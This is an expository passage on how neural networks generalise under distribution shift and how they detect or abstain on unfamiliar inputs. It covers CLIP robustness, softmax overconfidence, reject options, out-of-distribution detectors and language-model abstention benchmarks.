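John Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that the pattern extends well beyond ImageNet. They plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data for many models and several tasks, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The points usually lay close to a straight line when the axes were stretched so that the step from 98% to 99% is longer than the step from 50% to 51%. Networks of different designs and sizes lay on the same line, as did older methods such as nearest neighbour.

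The line allows a developer to predict a drop in accuracy if other models have already been tested under the same shift. It also means that most ways of improving a model raise both scores together without reducing the gap more than expected. A network counts as unusually robust only if it lies above the line.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The pattern did not hold for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, or for a task of detecting cancer in microscope images of tissue, where models with similar accuracy on images from familiar hospitals differed widely on images from a new one. Damien Teney and colleagues later described data sets on which the two accuracies moved in opposite directions. This can happen when a feature, like Pomerleau's ditch, is useful only in the original setting. A model that relies on the feature more heavily is then more accurate in that setting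 and less accurate elsewhere. Developers therefore have to check whether the line holds for each new type of shift.

### CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a network that lay far above the line. Alec Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with accompanying text, by teaching it to match every image with its own text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without having been trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

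Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 that had trained on those examples. Both got 76.2% on the original test, but their results on shifted images were very different:

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht and colleagues' new photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual positions and rooms | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
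| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Recht and colleagues' line predicts that a network with 76.2% accuracy on the original test will get 64.4% on their new photographs. The ResNet scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores nearly six points higher. The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because that test's designers picked photographs that a closely related ResNet got wrong. CLIP's advantage in the other rows has no such simple explanation.

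The ResNet lost accuracy on the shifted sets partly because it had learned ImageNet too specifically. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's labelled examples, its accuracy on the original test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly.

CLIP also did poorly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits and one of the easiest tests. It classified only 88% of the digits correctly, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier had reached 95% in a 1998 study by LeCun and colleagues. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that looked like these digits. They concluded that CLIP did little to solve the problem of brittle generalisation, and that its strategy was to train on so much data that hardly any input would be unfamiliar.

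### Robustness or wider coverage

CLIP may have succeeded because training on varied images gives a network features that also work on unfamiliar ones. Alternatively, the internet images it was trained on may already have included many sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs, in which case the benchmarks did not test CLIP on unfamiliar kinds of image. Both explanations predict the same scores on existing benchmarks, but they predict different scores on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

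Alex Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that CLIP's advantage in robustness came from its training data. They varied the size of the training set, the use of text, the training method and the source of the images, and only a more diverse source of images made much difference to robustness. Training on ImageNet's own photographs with their original captions did not reproduce CLIP's advantage.

In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on LAION, a large public collection of images and text, after removing the images most similar to the test images. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. The models therefore had no closer matches to the test images than an ordinary ImageNet network has. Their accuracy fell on some of the shifted tests but remained high overall. This is strong evidence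 against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which CLIP succeeds because it has seen near-copies of the test images.

But removing the closest sketches of a violin leaves many other sketches in the training data. In a follow-up study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on natural photographs alone. These models did much worse on sketches and paintings than models whose training data included such images. The team concluded that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from training on images in the same style as the test images.

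The two experiments are consistent. A broadly trained network can recognise a violin in a sketch unlike any sketch of a violin it has seen, provided that it has seen many sketches. Photographs of violins help much less if the training data contains no sketches. This generalisation is useful, but it depends on the training data covering the style, and the digit experiment shows that accuracy can fall when it doesn't.

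### Newer distortions, and people

By 2025 the best models had little room left to improve on ImageNet-C, and it was unclear what their scores meant. Both problems arose because blur and compression are common on the internet, so large training collections contain them. Fanfei Li and colleagues therefore created LAION-C, a benchmark of six distortions that are unlikely to appear even in those collections. They include rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers, and brightening and darkening it in a checkerboard pattern. The new distortions caused serious difficulty for leading models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, which were current when the study began.

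Li and colleagues also tested people on the same images in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants. In 2018, by contrast, Geirhos and colleagues had found people more accurate than models on nearly every distortion. This had begun to change by 2021, when Geirhos and another team compared 52 models with people. The best models, most of which had trained on very large collections, were more accurate than people on most of the distorted image sets.

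Because the LAION-C distortions were designed to be absent from the training data, the result is better evidence of robustness than a high score on ImageNet-C. It also means that people no longer outperform models on tests of this type, an advantage that critics of neural networks often cited. Both studies used a small set of everyday categories, and people had to answer without the context that normally helps them. The 2021 study also found that models and people tended to fail on different images, so a model with a higher average accuracy can still make mistakes that a person would find baffling.

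### Tables of data

Broad pretraining has helped less with tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained networks of the same type as TabPFN. The tasks were to predict whether a borrower would repay, whether a child had a high blood lead level, and whether an American would vote. In the voting task, for example, the networks received data from every region except the South and then made predictions for southerners.

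The measure was the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reported losses under shift ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. They were smallest for voting, where most models scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on familiar regions, and largest for lead, where the shift was between households at different levels of poverty. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too, as in the linear relationship Miller and colleagues described. Pretraining on real tables rather than artificial ones raised scores but did not reduce the losses.

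Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse on every data set, but their own summary of the losses includes some slightly negative values, which are improvements. The loan results are especially uncertain because the familiar test set had only 278 borrowers, so chance alone could easily move a score by 0.03. Loza and colleagues also describe the change in the loan data as a label shift, but label shift does not affect this measure, which compares positive cases with negative ones regardless of how many there are of each. Any real loss on the loans must have come from some other change in the borrowers. The lead results are the study's best evidence that pretrained networks still lose performance when the population changes, and the losses there were modest.

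### Prompts to language models

A large language model's training distribution is hard even to identify. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that such models train in several stages on different data, much of which the developers do not disclose. A programming request in an unusual format may be familiar from the first stage, training on vast amounts of text, but unfamiliar from the later stage, training to follow instructions. The model may then have learned the answer but fail to do what the user asked. A question about last week's news is unfamiliar at every stage. Wang and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the model can supply the missing fact, so the system around it has to look the fact up.

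Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied the instruction-following stage. They used a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, which records when and roughly where each took place. They trained versions of three models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on the collection's English prompts and the chatbots' answers. Each version was trained on data from one period, user group or region, then answered prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version of the same model trained on data from that second period, group or region, and judged which was better.

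| Change in the prompts | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Later period | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 88% | 1% |

The rest were ties. Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as an average performance loss of 73%. That figure is the share of contests the model lost, and a losing answer can still be perfectly usable. The passage of time had only a small effect, which grew with the delay.

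The amount of shift does not explain the surprisingly large figures for user groups and regions. By the study's main measure of similarity between two sets of prompts, user groups differed from each other slightly less than time periods did, yet losses were twice as frequent. The study's design is a more likely explanation. In the time tests, the rival was trained on the same earlier months plus some later ones, so the two versions shared much of their data. In the other tests, their data came from separate groups. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly with small changes, so the rival's training data may have included near-copies of the test questions.

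The results therefore show mainly that instruction data from the target users greatly helps a small model. They are weaker evidence that models break down when their users change. The larger version, with 14 billion weights, lost about as often as the one with 7 billion. The study did not test the much larger models that most people use, whose training data probably cover far more kinds of user.

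## Inputs that belong to no known class

A classifier can still correctly label images obscured by fog, unfamiliar handwriting or images from another hospital, because the right answer is one of its classes. When a digit classifier receives a photograph of a cat, no digit is the right answer, so it can avoid an error only by declining to answer, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.

### Softmax and forced choice

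Most modern classifiers compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the scores are f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₙ))

where exp(f) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power f. Each probability is a share of the same total, so the probabilities always add up to one, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

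Suppose the cat gets a score of 3 for "8", 1 for "3" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and eight ones, which add up to 30.8, so the network answers "8" with a confidence, or highest class probability, of 65%. Lowering all ten scores by 100 points would shrink every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, so softmax probabilities measure only how well each class fits relative to the others, not how well any of them fits overall.

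Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested a digit classifier that misread only 0.5% of ordinary test digits. Its average confidence was 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on grey photographs of animals and vehicles. Forcing a classifier to choose a known class is therefore most misleading when the input resembles those classes.

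### Rising confidence far from the data

Confidence can also increase as an input moves away from the training data. In a network of rectified linear units with two classes and no thresholds, multiplying all the inputs by five multiplies every unit's total by five, and so also the difference between the two class scores. If that difference was originally 2, the confidence rises from 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, to 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.995%, although the new input may be unlike anything in the training data.

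Hein and colleagues proved that, for networks of rectified linear units with the usual types of layer, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100%. This holds even when the network has thresholds, as real networks do.

This happens because, far enough from the training data, each class score of such a network changes at a constant rate, which also explains Xu and colleagues' results on extrapolation. The score with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The theorem requires that no two classes ever have scores with identical slopes, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet.

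No cut-off on confidence can therefore catch all unfamiliar inputs. In radial basis function networks, however, all class scores approach zero far from the data, so softmax gives ten classes about 10% each. The same fall to zero spoiled Richard and Lippmann's probability estimates, but here it is useful because a cut-off can reject inputs with such low confidence.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because brightness has a maximum and nobody can multiply an image's values indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested images of random noise, multiplying their values until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. This typically took a factor of 1.5 for the digit reader and 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, more than 98% of the images still produced a confidence above 95% in both networks.

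### Confident labels for meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for meaningless images that networks would label with high confidence. Their program made random changes to a population of images and kept those that most increased the network's confidence in each class. For a network that classified digits, the program needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked nothing like digits but received at least 99.99% confidence.

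The search was harder with a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the program altered pixels individually, the median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second program, which generated patterns with symmetry and repetition, reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds.

Many of these patterns contained features typical of the class. The "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns the features that separate its classes rather than everything typical of their members. It can then assign to starfish a far larger region of input space than starfish photographs occupy. *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* describes the same weakness in military target recognition,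 where many neural classifiers fail to separate targets from everything else because their decision boundaries are open.

Like adversarial examples, these images came from a deliberate search, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. In Hein and colleagues' tests, the digit reader's confidence on blurred random noise averaged only 46%, but the CIFAR-10 network's averaged 83% on similar noise.

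Nguyen and colleagues tested a possible remedy by adding a class for meaningless images, retraining the networks and running the search again. The digit reader was as easy to fool as before, even after 15 rounds of retraining, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set. With ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had made those pictures with the same kind of pattern generator, so the network had learned to detect the generator's style rather than the absence of a known object.

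Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, argues that an "unknown" class is not enough because nobody knows the distribution of everything that is not a digit, whereas training examples of sevens can represent future sevens.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

A digit classifier needs different kinds of rejection for a half-erased 8 and a letter B. The standard rule for ambiguous inputs like the 8 comes from C. K. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A system accepts the most probable class only if its probability is at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold. Richard and Lippmann's suggestion for reading cheques follows this rule.

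The best threshold depends on costs. Suppose having a person check a digit costs 2 cents and correcting an error costs 20 cents. If the most probable class has probability p, accepting it costs 20(1 − p) cents on average. Rejection is cheaper when 1 − p is more than 2/20, so the system should reject any digit with p below 0.9. In general, the threshold t on 1 − p is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

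Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from rejection rates alone, without an answer key. If r(t) is the proportion of inputs rejected at threshold t, the error rate among all inputs is

e(t) = (area under r between 0 and t) − t × r(t)

For example, a network might be certain about 90% of digits and give the other 10% a top probability of 0.7. It rejects 10% of the digits at any threshold below 0.3 and none above it. At t = 0.5, the area is 0.3 × 10%, or 3%, and r(t) is zero, so the error rate is 3%. Counting the errors directly also gives 3%, because the network accepts every digit and misclassifies 30% of the uncertain 10%.

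Both results depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Chow assumed that the designer knows all the classes. Dalitz describes a case in which this is false, the recognition of symbols in a Greek chant book from 1847, where poor printing broke some symbols into fragments. A fragment belongs to no class, but its class probabilities still add up to one, and it may resemble one symbol far more than the rest. For such cases, Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson proposed a second kind of rejection in 1993, which applies to inputs that lie too far from all the training examples.

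Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs also differ in their causes and remedies. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that more training data may not reduce ambiguity, because the input may lack the information needed to classify it, as with the half-erased 8, or the model may be too simple to draw the right boundary. Unfamiliar inputs can come from rare situations, broken sensors, deliberate deception or gradual change in the world. A filter that uses only the input can catch unfamiliar cases before they reach the classifier, but detecting familiar-looking cases that are ambiguous normally requires information from the classifier.

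### Early tests of familiarity

In an adaptive resonance network, the input first activates the category that fits it best. The network then calculates the proportion of the input's active features that also appear in that category's prototype, and compares it with a setting called vigilance. If seven of ten active features match, the proportion is 0.7, so the input joins the category when vigilance is set to 0.6. If vigilance is 0.8, the network switches that category off and tries another. If no category passes, it starts a new one.

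In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) explain that low vigilance produces broad categories and high vigilance narrow ones. At very high vigilance, the network stores individual examples instead of general prototypes. Vigilance therefore controls both how widely the network generalises and how readily it treats an input as new, much as Hopfield's familiarity threshold affected both rejection and repair.

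Granger, Grossberg and colleagues, in *Familiarity Discrimination of Radar Pulses*, report that a network of this family identified unfamiliar inputs accurately only when vigilance was close to 1, a setting that created too many categories during training. They instead set vigilance to zero and added a separate test of how close an input came to the range of training examples in its chosen category.

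A neural network was trained on pulses from nine ships' navigation radars, then tested on new pulses from those radars and on pulses from three others. It accepted 95% of the familiar pulses and 2% of the unfamiliar ones. A nearest-neighbour method using 25 neighbours accepted 93% and 2%. The network's advantage was therefore mainly in memory, since it stored the equivalent of 21 patterns and the nearest-neighbour method had to store 446.

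Simulated radar images of 36 aircraft shapes, half of them familiar, were harder. From a single view, the network accepted 77% of familiar aircraft and 24% of unfamiliar ones. When 100 views of each aircraft were combined, it accepted 99% of the familiar aircraft and 6% of the unfamiliar ones. Combining views helped in much the same way that averaging reduces random noise, but many applications provide only one image.

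Bishop took a more general approach in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). A network's output deserves little trust where training inputs are rare, so he proposed estimating the density of training inputs around each new input and treating the new input as novel if that density is low. He demonstrated the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying several fluids at once.

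Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, combined a density estimate with a classifier to monitor a 34-metre antenna that NASA used to track spacecraft. A neural network with eight hidden units distinguished normal operation from three known faults, using 12 measurements derived from the antenna's sensors. Thousands of other faults were possible, each too rare to collect examples of, so Smyth added an "unknown" state. By Bayes' rule, its probability is

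uU / (uU + kK)

where u and k are the densities of the observed measurements under unknown and known conditions, and U and K are how often the two kinds of condition occur. If unknown conditions occur 5% of the time, u is 0.1 and k is 0.001, the result is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00095), or 84%. The network then divides the remaining 16% among the states it knows.

During a one-hour test, the antenna's sensors recorded large disturbances of unknown origin between the eighth and tenth minutes. Used alone, the neural network classified them as a known fault, while the system that combined it with a density model put them in the unknown state. The combined system also detected every known fault that Smyth deliberately left out of its training. The density model by itself detected unknown states about as well but was much worse at telling the known ones apart.

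Choosing u is difficult because it describes conditions that nobody has seen. Smyth spread it evenly over a limited range of values and called the choice "basically ill-posed". He also estimated k from only two of the 12 measurements, because density estimates quickly become unreliable as the number of inputs grows. This problem is worse for images, since even a small colour photograph has thousands of inputs.

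### Confidence, energy and distance

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple test for modern networks that treats low softmax confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. This confidence is unreliable as a probability, and they reported that a digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%. The method can still work if familiar inputs usually receive higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. It became the baseline for judging more complicated detectors.

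Hein and colleagues' results for ordinary networks show how much the baseline's success depends on the unfamiliar images. The last column gives the proportion that the detector wrongly accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar images:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Grey photographs | 49% | 0.3% |
| Digits | Clothing | 65% | 12% |
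| Digits | Letters | 82% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 72% |

Detection is often scored instead with the measure that Loza and colleagues used for tables, which in this case is the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. For the CIFAR-10 network and house numbers, this score was 85%, which seems respectable, but the detector let 78% of the house numbers through.

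Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2020. The energy of an input is

−log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(fₙ))

and higher energy suggests that the input is unfamiliar. For the cat with scores of 3, 1 and eight zeros, the energy is −3.4. When all the scores are 100 points lower, the energy rises to 96.6, although softmax confidence remains 65%. Energy thus recovers the overall level that softmax discards. On average, it reduced the proportion of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. It still fails on distant inputs if the winning score keeps rising with distance, because the energy then keeps falling.

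Another group of methods measures distances between the values that inputs produce in a hidden layer. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues calculated the average values for each class and measured how far a new input was from the nearest average, relative to the class's normal spread in each direction. A difference of 5 is large in a direction where the class typically varies by 1, but not where it varies by 10. In their test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, this reduced the rate of wrong acceptances from about two thirds to about 4%. However, they had tuned the method with some of the house numbers, so the test did not show how well it detects a completely unexpected kind of input.

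Developers can also train the classifier itself to be less confident. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including the noise that most increased confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut wrong acceptances of house numbers from 78% to 12% without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. Wrong acceptances of CIFAR-100 photographs, which show real objects outside the network's ten classes, stayed at about 71%.

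OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compares such methods under common conditions. Jingyang Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023. With an ImageNet classifier, the approximate probabilities of ranking a familiar image above an unfamiliar one were:

| Method | Unknown classes similar to known ones | Very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76% | 85% |
| Energy | 76% | 89% |
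| Distance to class averages | 55% | 74% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 71% | 90% |
| Energy after removing weak hidden activity | 78% | 96% |

The newer methods are clearly better than the baseline at detecting images very different from the training images, such as textures, but the best of them is only two points better on similar classes. Measuring distance to class averages, which worked very well on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, was barely better than chance on similar classes, although OpenOOD used a simpler version of the method. No method was best on every data set, so results from one pair of image collections are a poor guide to results from another.

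### Density models that preferred foreign images

By 2018 neural networks could estimate the density of whole photographs, which seemed to make Bishop's method practical for images. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained one such model on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, including those in its own training set. In bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density, house numbers took 2.39, new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46 and the training photographs 3.39. A model trained on images of clothing likewise assigned higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing.

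An input can have high probability density without being typical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have about 600 heads that practically every real run is one of them, and a run of 1,000 heads would be good evidence of a different coin.

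Similarly, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this largely to the statistics of the images. House-number photographs vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs around a similar average, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. A model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower densities.

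Nalisnick and another team later proposed checking whether an input's density is close to the usual value, rather than just high. Jie Ren and colleagues divided the density by that of a second model, trained on deliberately corrupted images to capture general background statistics. For clothing and digits, this raised the probability of ranking a familiar image above an unfamiliar one from 9% to 99%. The original model did far worse than chance because it usually ranked the unfamiliar image higher. The improvement is strong evidence that density models contain useful information, but extracting it also required choosing what counts as background.

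### Whether detectors answer the right question

In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that the difficulty with detectors built on ordinary classifiers is more basic than a poor choice of score. In outline:

1. Out-of-distribution detection asks whether an input came from a different source than the training data.
2. Softmax confidence shows how clearly the input favours one known class.
3. Distance in a hidden layer shows how much the input differs in features that the classifier learned to use.
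4. Inputs from another source can favour one class clearly and have familiar features, while familiar inputs can do neither.
5. Therefore these detectors make errors that better tuning cannot remove.

A classifier that separates cats from dogs does not need to represent wings. If an aeroplane happens to have the features that the network uses to identify cats, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence, and its hidden values may be close to those of real cats. The network will assign low confidence to a familiar animal that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar images did not remove this mismatch between separating known classes and recognising unfamiliar inputs. They argued that density models also have limitations.

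The fourth step is hard to dispute, since Nguyen and colleagues' images already provide examples. The detectors may still be useful, however. Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer suggested in 2022 that such detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Most images of textures lack the features of dogs and trucks, which would explain the high scores for very different images in OpenOOD. On this account, the detectors should fail when an unknown object shares many features with a known one, as the OpenOOD results for similar classes suggest.

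A stronger reply is that users often care less about where an input came from than about whether the answer will be wrong. Khaitan and Banerjee compared an ImageNet classifier's internal connections on ordinary photographs and on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes. The average separation between classes fell from 0.365 to 0.064, and the renditions often used connections similar to those used by their photographic counterparts. Khaitan and Banerjee suggest that reliable detection may need a different kind of training. But a painting of a penguin still belongs to the penguin class, so it should resemble the photographs, and a detector that rejected it would discard a correct answer.

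Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety monitors should catch the model's errors rather than out-of-distribution inputs as such. That same year, Paul Jaeger and colleagues compared how well different methods predicted several kinds of error, and found that simple softmax confidence performed best overall. This makes sense because ambiguity causes errors and confidence measures it directly.

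Changing the question does not help the detectors, however, when an object belongs to no known class, because any accepted answer is then an error. A monitor for a medical classifier must therefore be able to catch a new disease that looks like a known one, and current scores are weakest in such cases.

### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model also uses softmax, applying it to its whole vocabulary each time it chooses the next word or part of a word. But because that vocabulary includes the words for "I don't know", the model can decline to answer in its ordinary output, unlike a digit reader. Researchers call this abstention. Whether the model abstains when it should depends largely on how developers train and test it.

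AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests 20 language models on 20 data sets that include questions they should decline to answer. Some of these questions have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and others leave out necessary information or depend on facts that may have changed. For example, a model given only a train's speed and departure time can't work out when the train will arrive, so it should say that the distance is missing.

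Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, which such training concentrates on. The models sometimes expressed uncertainty while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Telling a model when to abstain helped, which suggests that some failures came from a habit of answering rather than an inability to recognise the problem.

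Adam Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation for such habits in September 2025. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing pays only when the probability of being right exceeds

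c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. This is Chow's rule with a threshold t of 1/4, because abstaining scores one point less than a correct answer and an error scores four points less.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show that accuracy alone can be misleading. Its o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would favour o4-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors.

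These questions all have answers, so the test measures whether models can detect gaps in their knowledge, whereas AbstentionBench mostly measures whether they can detect defects in the question. A model could do well on only one of these. A model could also avoid every error by refusing to answer anything, so abstention figures mean little without the number of correct answers.

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions that penalises wrong answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at the time, 53%, but it was far from the best at abstaining. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 26% for Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
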